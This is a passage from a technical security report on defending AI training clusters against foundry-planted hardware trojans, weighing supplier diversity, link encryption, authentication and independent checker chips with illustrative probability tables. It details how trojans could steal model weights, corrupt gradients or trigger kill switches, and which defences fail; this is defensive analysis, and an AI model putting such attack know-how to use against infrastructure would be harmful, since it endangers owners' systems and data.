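The most powerful AI chips are hard to buy from more than one foundry. Huawei's accelerators come mainly from Chinese factories and make up a small but growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. However, an American developer worried about tampering is unlikely to buy them. Less powerful chips from other foundries are easier to find, and they may be good enough to recompute a small sample of the work.

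### Several accelerator types, apparently in separate jobs

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that mixes suppliers. It said in April 2026 that it trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs so it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". This suggests that each job runs on one type of chip, and the trade press describes something similar. Maginative's *Anthropic Secures 1M Google TPUs While Keeping Amazon as Primary Training Partner* reports that the company uses TPUs for certain training runs, Trainium for a very large cluster called Project Rainier, and Nvidia GPUs where needed. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the TPU and Trainium fleets as parallel stacks in two companies' clouds.

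A single training run could still span two chip types, but separate runs are much easier. A mixed run would have to balance work between chips of different speeds and handle their different rounding.

Other large developers are moving in the same direction. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing billions in chips designed for their own workloads, although Nvidia still has about 70% of the market. Servers with custom chips are expected to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026.

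When each type of accelerator runs separate jobs, a kill switch that disables one type stops only the jobs on that type, and the owner can move the most important ones if their checkpoints load on other hardware. But if the owner runs the same model on three types, a trojan in any of them can steal all the weights. Running separate jobs also doesn't reveal corrupted results, because no two chips do the same work unless the owner deliberately repeats some of it.

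### The odds with two suppliers

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of two suppliers' chips, and that the two outcomes are independent. This probability and the others below are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the mathematics of reliability to deliberate attacks. They accept that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, but still think the calculations are useful, because one design can be better than another across a wide range of inputs even when each input is a guess.

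Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. To stop every accelerator, the attacker needs a kill switch in both suppliers' chips, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. To steal the weights, the attacker needs only one supplier if each supplier's chips handle the whole model. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Adding a second supplier therefore makes total shutdown one-twentieth as likely and theft nearly twice as likely.

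Littlewood and Strigini describe the same asymmetry for servers. Several servers that provide the same service protect against an attacker who has to disable all of them. But if compromising one is enough to subvert the whole set, the servers form a series system, in which each extra server adds another weak point.

Partial shutdowns also become more common, since there is a 9.75% chance that the attacker can disable at least one supplier's chips. If each supplier provides half the cluster, the average loss of capacity is still 5%, the same as with one supplier. The owner is more likely to lose half the cluster but much less likely to lose all of it. That is usually a good trade, because the remaining half can still finish a training run, though later than planned.

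### When one attack reaches both suppliers

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common cause, such as an attacker inside a shared foundry, that compromises every supplier at once. If the common cause doesn't occur, the independent odds apply. The chance that the attacker can stop every accelerator is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%,

against 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9% with one supplier. The benefit of the second supplier falls from twentyfold to about threefold. The chance of a leak through at least one supplier rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0975 ≈ 11.6%.

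| What the attacker can do | One supplier | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every accelerator, no common cause | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Stop every accelerator, 2% common cause | 6.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Steal the weights, no common cause | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| Steal the weights, 2% common cause | 6.9% | 11.6% | 16.0% |

Adding suppliers cannot bring the chance of total shutdown below the 2% risk from a common cause. A third supplier lowers it only from 2.2% to 2.0%, whereas halving the common-cause risk would lower it to about 1.2% with only two suppliers. An owner may therefore gain more from a second supplier that uses a different foundry than from a third that uses the same one.

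The 2% may also be too low. If nearly all leading accelerators come from one foundry, suppliers share much of the risk from a foundry-level attacker. If the chance of a common cause is 5%, adding a second supplier cuts the chance of total shutdown by less than half.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more general formula for two defences, A and B, that face the same unknown attack:

*P*(both fail) = *Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + covariance.

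*Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are the chances that each fails, and the covariance measures how far the two tend to fail against the same attacks. The formula was illustrated with intrusion detectors, but it works for suppliers too. With a 2% common cause, each supplier has a 6.9% chance of being compromised. Multiplying the two chances gives only about 0.5%, and the covariance adds almost 1.8 percentage points, so most of the risk of total shutdown comes from what the suppliers share.

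Software experiments show the same pattern. Engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. Instead, the failures were strongly correlated, and in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product of the versions' failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". Still, systems that combined several versions were much more reliable on average than single versions.

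These experiments concerned accidental bugs. An attacker can choose the shared part on purpose, so the correlation between chip suppliers could well be worse.

### Comparing two answers, or three

A second supplier helps against result corruption by giving the owner another answer to compare. If only one supplier's chips contain a trojan, a difference larger than ordinary rounding differences will reveal the error. But the owner won't know which answer is wrong, and might distrust the sound chips. If the owner halts training at every disagreement, a trojan could stall the run by making errors.

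With three suppliers, the owner can take a majority vote. The vote can fail only if at least two suppliers are compromised, which under the same independent odds has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

A 2% common cause raises this to 2.7%. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is probably lower, because the attacker also has to make two trojans produce matching errors, an extra step that a kill switch doesn't require. If the errors differ, there is no majority, and the owner at least knows something is wrong.

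The owner can settle a disagreement between two suppliers' accelerators without a third large fleet. If both accelerators record their intermediate results, the owner can find the first operation on which they disagree and repeat only that one on a trusted ordinary processor. Multiplying two 8192-by-8192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations, so a processor that performs 10¹² operations per second needs about a second to repeat the multiplication. That would be far too slow for training, but if a trojan causes many disagreements, the owner will soon learn which supplier's chips contain it.

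The number of suppliers also matters for combining gradients with a median, which works only if fewer than half of the groups are compromised. If two suppliers each equip half the groups, a trojan in one supplier's accelerators reaches half of them, so the median gives no guarantee. Splitting the groups equally among three suppliers keeps the share it reaches to a third, which is below the limit.

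### Splitting a model between suppliers

A second supplier makes theft more likely only if each supplier's chips handle the whole model. If the owner runs the first half of the model's layers on one supplier's accelerators and the second half on another's, an attacker who wants to copy all the weights through the accelerators needs trojans in both. The probability of such a theft falls to 0.25%, or 2.2% with the common cause. Using two suppliers can therefore help as much against theft of the complete weights as against total shutdown.

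A thief who has compromised one supplier still gets half the weights. The thief could also see the training text from either side of the split, because the chips with the first layers receive it as input and the chips with the last layers need it to compare the model's predictions with the real next token. With half the weights and ordinary text of their own, the thief could train a replacement for the missing half. It is unclear how much less compute this would take than training a whole new model. The compression experiments by Brown and colleagues don't measure this, because their thief had an approximate version of every weight.

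The numbers that pass between the two halves would make the replacement easier to train, since they are one half's output and the other's input. But if the model passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers for each token, the data for 31 million tokens fills a terabyte, as much as the entire trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. An egress cap strict enough to protect the weights would therefore slow this theft too.

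The model's final outputs are far smaller, and the chips running the last layers have access to all of them. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets an SL5 system must protect, because an attacker could use them to distill the model, that is, train another model to imitate it. Either supplier's chips alone could also leak keys or clues about the training method.

The split also makes kill switches more dangerous, because a trojan in either supplier's chips can now stop the run. The chance of a trojan doing so is 9.75% rather than 0.25%. To restart on the surviving accelerators, the owner must load the missing half of the weights onto them, which ends the split.

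Other hardware can also undo the protection. If one host processor saves checkpoints of both halves, a trojan in that processor can read the whole model. Each half needs its own host processors, and its own network chips if those chips carry unencrypted weights.

Secret sharing is a better compromise for keys in storage. Littlewood and Strigini mention it as a way to survive partial damage while limiting what a partial attack reveals. An owner could divide the key to a stored model into three shares, each held in a different supplier's hardware, so that any two shares recover the key but one alone is useless. An attacker then needs two compromised suppliers to steal or destroy the key, which has a 0.7% chance under the independent odds. The protection ends when a chip combines the shares, because that chip then has the whole key.

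### The Rule of Two

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes heterogeneity, the use of diverse technologies in chosen parts of a system. NIST argues that this diversity protects against common-mode failures, including those caused by supply-chain attacks, and makes attackers do more work.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two network encryptors from different suppliers, in series, on each connection between buildings. It takes this requirement from the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA). For other components, it calls for a diverse supply base where feasible and other precautions where the market offers too little choice.

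The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts it again, so an outside eavesdropper has to defeat both. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention* likewise says that using two layers is meant to ensure an adversary can never break both by exploiting a single cryptographic implementation.

Putting two encryptors from different suppliers in series has the opposite effect to mixing accelerators. With the same illustrative 5% chance of a trojan for each supplier, the chance that an attacker can read the data is 0.25%, but the chance that a kill switch can cut the connection is 9.75%. A backup line needs encryptors from other suppliers, because if both lines use the same two models, a kill switch in either model can disable both.

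The SL5 draft defines different suppliers as different "manufacturers or companies producing the encryptors", so two companies whose chips come from the same foundry would qualify. This definition suits the draft's stated purpose of guarding against flaws in one supplier's firmware, hardware design, key management or protocol handling. It does not guarantee protection against an attacker at the foundry who alters both suppliers' chips.

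The NSA has loosened its rule on manufacturers, according to an archived page, NSA's *Components List*. One manufacturer can now supply both layers if it can show that the layers' code and cryptography are sufficiently independent. The agency also admits, in its paper on threat prevention, that it is often hard to find out where subcontractors build a product's components.

An owner who wants the Rule of Two to cover foundry attacks has to name the foundry in the purchase contract and ask for evidence of where the chips were made. This is more realistic for encryptors than for accelerators, because an encryptor does far less computing and may not need a chip from the most advanced production lines.

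### What a second supplier costs

Software tuned for one accelerator usually needs substantial work before it runs well on another. The owner has to pay for that work, test both versions and keep engineers who understand both. NIST warns that using diverse technologies adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations.

Each supplier also brings its own firmware, drivers, update servers and maintenance staff, which give ordinary hackers more ways in. If a company mainly fears theft, and its chips all come from the same foundry anyway, a second supplier could easily do more harm than good.

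The second supplier may also be less secure than the first. If the first has a 5% chance of being compromised and the second 15%, the chance that both are compromised is 0.75%, well below the 5% for the first supplier alone. But the chance that at least one can leak the weights rises from 5% to 19.25%, nearly four times as high.

Littlewood and Strigini warn designers about this trade-off between the quality of each component and the difference between them. They recommend "tailored diversity" where a designer knows enough, which means choosing a second component for its strength against the attacks most likely to defeat the first. For a cluster, that could mean a chip from another foundry, made on an older process whose chips inspectors can still photograph reliably. The chip would be too slow to train a large model, but it could check which of two faster accelerators is right when their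 results differ.

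## Encrypting links, tested against the three payloads

Encryptors from two suppliers can protect a cable between buildings, but most of a cluster's traffic stays inside one building, where it travels between accelerators through network controllers and switches. Any of these parts may contain a trojan. Link encryption can keep them from reading or altering the data they carry only if they don't hold the key.

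### What encryption and authentication guarantee

Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key but doesn't stop them from changing it. In AES-GCM, the method Nvidia's accelerators use, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit in the decrypted one, so a switch could damage a gradient it cannot read.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that message authentication prevents this. The sender uses the key to calculate a tag from the encrypted message and sends the tag with the message. The receiver recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of guessing the tag. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone sends it again.

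A valid authentication tag proves that a chip with the key sent exactly these bits, but not that the bits are a correct result. Neither encryption nor authentication can ensure that a switch delivers them.

### Which chip holds the key

With hop-by-hop encryption, each cable has its own key, and a switch decrypts every message and encrypts it again for the next cable. This stops someone who taps a cable from reading the messages, but a trojan in the switch can still read them all. With end-to-end encryption, the sending and receiving accelerators share a key, and the switch needs to read only the address.

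A buyer may have to ask whether the switches in a product hold encryption keys. For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs, as encrypted on Blackwell accelerators, but they don't state whether the switches on that path hold keys.

Encryption sometimes happens outside both the accelerator and the switch. According to *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), cloud providers that encrypt all their data-centre traffic generally do so in the network interface controller, which then has both the plaintext and the key. An owner can also put separate inline encryptors on the cables. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, describes a related device for accelerators that lack built-in security features. It slowed their test programs by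 1.5 to 5% on average. Their threat model excludes hardware trojans, and a trojan in that device would have access to all the data that passes through it.

| Where encryption happens | Can an altered switch read the data? | Can an altered network controller? | Can an altered accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every hop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the network controllers | No | Yes | Yes |
| In inline encryptors between servers and switches | No | Yes | Yes |
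| In inline encryptors at the edge of the building | Yes, inside the building | Yes | Yes |
| In the accelerators | No | No | Yes |

### A trojan in a switch

End-to-end encryption stops an altered switch from stealing weights, because the switch has nothing readable to pass on. It also stops the switch from corrupting results unnoticed. If the switch changes a message, the receiver rejects it and asks for it again, and if failures repeat on one path, the owner knows to inspect that path. But the training software must treat a missing message as a failure. If it carried on without the missing gradients, the switch could influence training by choosing which ones to drop.

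Encryption still leaves the timing and length of messages visible at the switch. *NVBleed* (2025) shows that NVLink timing and performance counters can reveal which application is running on a GPU. Its measurements were taken inside a virtual machine on two older generations of NVLink, not at a switch. But a switch handles every message, so measurements there would probably reveal at least as much.

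Traffic volume can also reveal the size of a model. If each accelerator holds a full copy and the cluster sums gradients by the usual method, each one sends about two numbers per weight at every step, so anyone measuring the traffic can estimate the number of weights. The model's size is a minor secret compared with the weights. Sending at a constant rate would hide it but use extra network capacity.

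Encryption does not stop a kill switch in the switch chip, because the chip can drop or delay every message without reading it. The attacker might even use the visible traffic pattern to choose when to trigger the kill switch, since weeks of heavy, regular traffic suggest a large training run.

### Switches that add up gradients

Some clusters can reduce traffic by letting switches read the data. Accelerators that train together each need the sum of all their gradients, which they get through an operation called an allreduce. When the accelerators do the adding, each one sends about twice as many numbers as there are gradients. *Flare* (2021) explains that adding in the switches halves this traffic, because each accelerator then sends its gradients only once. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) cites earlier work in which adding in the network cut delays by a factor of 3 to 18 and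 made programs 1.5 to 5.5 times faster.

A switch cannot add numbers under ordinary encryption, because the sum of two encrypted numbers doesn't decrypt to the sum of the originals. An owner who wants end-to-end encryption therefore normally gives up adding in the switch. If accelerators spend 10% of each training step waiting for these sums, and giving this up doubles both the traffic and the wait, each step takes about 10% longer.

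*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* suggests that operators might leave training traffic unencrypted in exchange for the gain in speed. It also considers having switches decrypt and re-encrypt the data, which would probably be expensive and would give an altered switch the encryption keys.

Chrapek and colleagues found a way for switches to add numbers they cannot read. Each sender adds a secret random number to its value, and the receivers subtract the sum of the random numbers from the result. Suppose the values are 12, 30 and 7, the random numbers are 85, 40 and 64, and everyone keeps only the last two digits. The switch receives 97, 70 and 71 and returns 38. The random numbers add up to 189, which is kept as 89. Subtracting 89 from 38 gives −51, and adding back 100 gives 49, the correct sum of the three values. The system reached about 80% of the network's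 normal throughput.

This method stops theft by the switch but doesn't by itself prevent corruption. If the switch returns 39 instead of 38, the receivers get 50 and have no reason to doubt it. Chrapek and colleagues focus on confidentiality and treat authentication as a separate problem. *NET-SA* (2025) instead gives the switch the starting values for the random numbers and gives a server the disguised gradients, so neither can read an individual gradient alone. Trojans in both could still recover the gradients by combining the data.

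### A trojan in the accelerator

An accelerator computes on plaintext and holds the keys for its encrypted links, so link encryption has no effect on a trojan inside the chip. The trojan can read the weights before the chip encrypts them. If it corrupts a result, the chip encrypts the wrong number and attaches a valid authentication tag. The trojan can also stop the chip from working. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the SL5 draft that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

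Attestation doesn't solve this. In attestation, a chip uses a key built in during manufacturing to sign a report that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. A trojan circuit can leave the firmware untouched, so the report remains correct.

Encryption may even help the trojan hide. If two altered accelerators exchange secrets, a monitor on the cable sees only random-looking data. An altered accelerator could also generate keys that the attacker can predict, and the attacker could then read its traffic from any cable it crosses. Giving the monitor a copy of the keys would let it inspect the messages, but a trojan in the monitor's own chip could then steal everything. An egress cap avoids this problem because it only counts bits and needs no keys.

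Owners also lose some diagnostic tools. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling and makes a standard timing function unreliable, because both could leak protected data. Owners can still measure how fast each job runs overall, but it is harder to find out why one chip is slow.

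### What authentication can do against a kill switch

Link encryption probably does nothing against a kill switch. A counter inside the chip can trigger it without any message, and a trigger pattern hidden in the training data still reaches the accelerator in plaintext. Encryption also can't keep a network switch running if a trojan shuts it down. Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial of service as out of scope for Nvidia's confidential mode.

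Authentication can block a command that someone injects on the wire. If an intruder's device on a cable or an altered switch forges a message telling every accelerator to stop, the accelerators reject it because the sender lacks the key. This stops the kill switch if it depends on that message and the trojan sits behind the circuit that checks authentication tags.

A foundry-level attacker, though, can place the trojan where it reads the incoming signal before the tag check. The trojan then receives the forged command even though the chip discards the message. To prevent this, a separately made device in front of the accelerator would have to check the tags and pass on only valid messages.

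Even with such a device, the following triggers remain:

- a running-time counter or a calendar date
- a pattern in training data or prompts that arrive from a legitimate sender
- a command from any chip that holds a valid key, including another altered accelerator
- a signal in the timing of valid messages
- any trigger inside a switch or the checking device itself, either of which can cut the connection

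Authentication therefore works against commands from outsiders and altered switches, but not against commands that altered accelerators send one another. If the owner has already closed all outside links and controls access to the cables, authentication mainly protects against forged commands from switches.

### What encryption costs today

Nvidia's Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, leaves NVLink unencrypted when eight GPUs work together in confidential mode. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system provides confidential computing across 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts the entire NVLink fabric.

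Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential mode by running each job with it on and off on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They work at Confidential.ai, which is separate from Nvidia but presumably has a commercial interest in the technology.

| Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% less output |
| Answering prompts on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% less output |
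| Answering prompts with a 229-billion-weight model on eight GPUs | About 3% less output |
| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11 to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

Much of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from encrypting the commands that start each piece of work. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer, so the roughly 185 commands in one test added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands.

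Training slows because traffic between GPUs is encrypted, which software cannot avoid. Eight-bit training slows more because its arithmetic finishes sooner while the traffic stays the same, so communication takes up a larger share of each step. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, allreduce speed fell about 16%, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and the delay for small messages roughly quadrupled. These results conflict with a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, which says performance won't degrade because the hardware encrypts at nearly full speed.

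Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance for answering prompts. Its table shows losses of 1 to 7.5%, in line with the independent results for well-configured systems. The baseline ran without an optional setting that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the comparison may understate the loss.

Asad and Grunseid found that with confidential mode on, NVLink switches could no longer send one message to several GPUs at once. Nvidia's in-switch addition normally relies on the same feature, so it is probably unavailable too. Encryption doesn't fully explain the restriction, because Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the feature as unsupported even in the Hopper mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted.

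None of these measurements covers a cluster of many servers, where the slowdown could be much larger. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a network controller and GPU memory, so data for another server must pass through the host processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between host and GPU, a fifth of what a 400 Gbit/s network link can carry. A newer standard for connecting devices securely could restore the direct route, but their system didn't yet support it.

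### The SL5 draft and encryptors that fail closed

Weight Enclaves, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires accelerators to encrypt and authenticate everything they send to one another. Data must also arrive encrypted from its origin, and the accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting the data. The accelerator must keep its keys in a dedicated part that the host cannot read. These rules protect against a compromised host or a tapped cable, but they leave the keys inside a chip that the foundry may have altered. The rule on traffic between accelerators doesn't mention switches, so an owner who wants protection from compromised switches should specify that switches hold no keys.

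Both encryptors in each pair linking buildings must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must also run through physically protected cabling, even when encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues still say it is an open question whether any long-distance connection can withstand a nation-state attacker.

A second open question is what happens when an encryptor fails. One that fails open lets data through unencrypted, while one that fails closed blocks all traffic. Failing closed protects secrets, but it lets a kill switch cut off traffic just by making the encryptor fail. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for encryptors.

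Suppose each encryptor works 99.9% of the time. A connection with two at each end needs all four, so it works 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time and is down for about 35 hours a year. Adding a second line reduces this to about eight minutes if the two lines fail independently. They would not fail independently if both used an encryptor model that contained a kill switch.

If the connection is blocked, training inside a single-site Weight Enclave can continue, although staff elsewhere lose access. A training run spread over several sites would stall at its next data exchange. Staff might then bypass the failed encryptors, which would expose the traffic. The owner therefore needs a tested backup line and a rule against bypassing before the first outage.

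## Independent checking chips outside the accelerator

Link encryption can't restrain an altered accelerator, because the accelerator holds the keys. An independent checker might restrain it. This separately designed and manufactured chip inspects, limits or verifies what an untrusted chip sends. Even a slow, simple checker can limit what the accelerator does to the rest of the cluster, and its simplicity makes it much easier to inspect than an accelerator.

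Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, give three reasons why an independent checking chip can work. Checking a computation can be much simpler than doing it, irreparable harm generally requires the computer to send something out, and checking what leaves a computer is more practical than checking everything that happens inside it. This reasoning doesn't cover a kill switch, which does harm by stopping the computer's output.

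### What a checker needs

The bound holds only under four conditions.

- The accelerator has no path around the checker. Many accelerators connect to two data networks and a management controller, so a checker on one of these leaves the others open.
- The checker can keep up with the traffic. If it can't, it slows the cluster or has to let some data through unchecked.
- The checker enforces the right rule. "Send at most this many bits per second" is easy to build into a chip, but "send only correct gradients" is not.
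- The attacker doesn't control the checker's maker.

These conditions are hard to meet together. A checker close to the accelerator can monitor more but has to be faster. A faster chip usually needs a more advanced factory, which leaves the owner fewer makers to choose from.

### The FlexHEG interlock

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a checker that sits directly on an accelerator's data path. It is meant to let AI developers prove to regulators or other countries what they have used their chips for. The proposal therefore mainly guards against a cheating owner, whereas here the owner needs protection. Much of the hardware would still be the same.

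The checker consists of an interlock, which all data and instructions must pass through, and an auditable "guarantee processor" that controls the interlock. The interlock decrypts incoming data for the accelerator. When the accelerator sends a result, the guarantee processor can read it in a buffer and apply its rule. The interlock then encrypts the result with a key that only approved recipients have, and passes it on.

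This arrangement keeps the network keys out of the accelerator. A trojan there could still put stolen weights into outgoing messages, but only approved recipients could decrypt them, even if an altered switch diverted copies. The interlock also treats the accelerator as a black box, so the owner doesn't need the supplier's design secrets.

Petrie and Aarne consider building the interlock into the accelerator die, a chiplet next to it, the stacked memory or a separate network device. They expect the die to be the most secure location, since signals that stay inside a chip are hard to tamper with. But it is the worst choice for an owner who distrusts the foundry, because the factory that altered the accelerator would also make the interlock.

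A replacement network interface controller is more promising. It can come from another manufacturer, and modern ones handle up to 100 gigabytes per second (800 Gbit/s). But it can't check the data that accelerators exchange over NVLink, which carries up to 900 gigabytes per second on Nvidia's H100. The owner would have to treat all the accelerators that share an NVLink network as one untrusted unit. That is acceptable for catching leaks, since stolen data has to leave the unit eventually, but an altered accelerator could pass wrong results to its neighbours unchecked.

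Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. To check results, they would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell accelerator, about 0.5% of the total. For an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 5 × 10¹² operations per second, a heavy load for a small chip made on an old process.

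FlexHEG also includes an enclosure to protect against physical tampering. In one version, the enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when its sensors detect a break-in, for instance by discharging capacitors into the chip or burning it with a reactive powder. An owner who is worried only about the foundry should leave out this disabling mechanism because it amounts to a kill switch.

### Monitoring without blocking

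A checker can also read a copy of the traffic without altering the original. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways to verify how countries use AI chips, two of which rely on separate devices outside the chips. In one, network taps would record a random sample of the data that servers exchange, and a small trusted cluster would compare it with what the declared work should produce. In the other, analog sensors would measure power use and similar signals.

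Baker and colleagues say that taps on the links of individual accelerators would be very difficult to build, because those links carry terabytes per second and some are proprietary. Taps between servers handle about 100 gigabytes per second. Even at that rate, a one-terabyte drive fills up in ten seconds, so the tap has to sample or process the data immediately.

An owner looking for corrupted results could use such a tap to collect inputs and outputs, then recompute a random sample on the trusted cluster. If that cluster uses a different kind of chip, rounding differences make the comparison less exact. Emulating the original accelerator exactly would avoid this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself. At that rate, checking one piece of work in a million would cost about 1% as much as the whole run.

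Power sensors are much less useful here. Baker and colleagues want to use them to detect large undeclared workloads, but a trojan can draw far too little power to be detected this way. The trigger in *A2* drew half a microwatt or less, while an accelerator can draw a kilowatt.

A tap is safer than an interlock in that it can fail without stopping the traffic. But it can't block a leak, and it needs the keys to read encrypted traffic. Baker and colleagues warn that taps could themselves contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They recommend simple, open designs and physical limits on what the devices can transmit. In many cases they also recommend having no internet connection, which makes it hard to send a command to many taps at once.

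### TrustGuard

TrustGuard, the design by Zhang and colleagues, holds back a computer's output until a checker called the Sentry has verified it. The Sentry sits between an untrusted processor and every device that connects the computer to the outside. The processor runs a signed program and sends the Sentry a record of the data it loads and the result of each instruction. The Sentry repeats each calculation and compares the results. It can check several instructions at once, because the record already contains the values that later instructions need. It also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the computer's memory, so the processor can't supply false data unnoticed. Output waits in a buffer until every check it depends on has passed.

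In simulations with a 2 GHz processor, a 1 GHz Sentry and a link of 16 gigabytes per second between them, programs ran about 15% slower on average. Halving the link's speed increased the slowdown to 28%. Energy use rose by 41%, about half of which went to the Sentry. The researchers built a Sentry on an FPGA from 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 lines for a simple processor and between 15,000 and 23,000 for three faster ones.

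The prototype protects a processor with a single core. Zhang and colleagues say that giving each core of a larger processor its own Sentry would require an infeasible amount of bandwidth, and that the Sentries would probably have to move onto the processor's die. The design also suits accelerators less well. The Sentry is simple because it leaves out the machinery that fetches and schedules instructions, but it still needs arithmetic units. Accelerators devote much more of their circuitry to arithmetic, so a Sentry for an accelerator could leave out much less.

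The researchers suggest reducing the work by having the Sentry check only a small trusted program, which checks the result of a large untrusted one. In a training cluster, that small program could be Freivalds' test for matrix products.

### Verifiable ASICs

An ASIC is a chip designed for one job. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a system called Zebra, in which a fast chip from an untrusted foundry does a computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof.

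Zebra treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The fast chip commits to an output, and the slow chip then sends it random numbers and asks for values calculated from them. The answers reduce a claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it. This continues back to the inputs, which the slow chip has and can check directly. If the output was wrong, some claim along the way must also be wrong, and it escapes only if the random numbers happen to hide the error. The chance of that is less than

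(log₂ *Y* + 5*d* log₂ *G*) ÷ *p*,

where *Y* is the number of outputs, *d* the number of layers and *G* the number of operations in each. All the arithmetic is done on remainders after division by *p*, a large prime number. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Wahby and colleagues estimated the resources needed by the pair of chips from circuit synthesis and simulation, without fabricating either one. They compared the pair with a trusted chip that does the whole computation itself. With a 350-nanometre trusted chip and a 7-nanometre untrusted one, the pair was up to two or three times better on two cryptography-related calculations. It outperforms the single trusted chip only when the two manufacturing processes are more than a decade apart and the computation includes tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it uses orders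 of magnitude more resources than running the untrusted chip without proofs.

The slow chip also uses up data that a trusted party has to prepare in advance and deliver on a drive. At 10,000 computations per second, a ten-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) point out in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* that cost calculations for verifiable ASICs ignore this preparation.

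Few owners could accept this much overhead for AI training. The proofs are also better suited to exact arithmetic with few comparisons, while training constantly rounds numbers. For matrix products, Freivalds' test takes far less computation and needs no proof from the accelerator.

### Myst

A more practical design exists for keys, the secrets that egress caps protect least. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, which spreads cryptographic work over several untrusted chips from separate supply chains. No chip ever holds the whole key, and the key stays secret as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one.

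To create a key, each chip picks a random number as its share and calculates a public value from it. The chips first exchange hashes of their public values and reveal the values only when all the hashes have arrived. Otherwise an altered chip could wait to see the others' values and then choose its own share to influence the combined key. The public values combine into one public key, and the chips can then decrypt or sign together without assembling the private key, a step that ordinary secret sharing would require.

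The prototype is a circuit board with 120 commercial security chips. The computing overhead for decryption and signing was below 1%. If each supplier has an independent probability *q* of being compromised, a group of *k* chips, each from a different supplier, keeps its key safe with probability 1 − *qᵏ*. With three suppliers and *q* = 5%, the chance of key theft is 0.0125%. As with accelerators, this figure would be far too optimistic if the suppliers shared a foundry.

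Myst is suited to protecting a master key that unlocks stored models or signs firmware. It can't protect the model once an accelerator has decrypted it, and its protocols don't cover matrix arithmetic. It is also easy to shut down because every chip in the group has to take part. With three suppliers, there is a 14.3% chance that at least one can stop the group from working. The design includes a way to share a key with a separate group, which an owner could keep as a backup.

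### Why a root of trust is not enough

Many servers already contain a small security component called a root of trust. It checks the signature on the server's firmware before the server starts, and can sign a report of what it found. Google's Titan is a separate chip that does this. Caliptra, an open-source design from companies including Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia, is meant to be built into larger chips.

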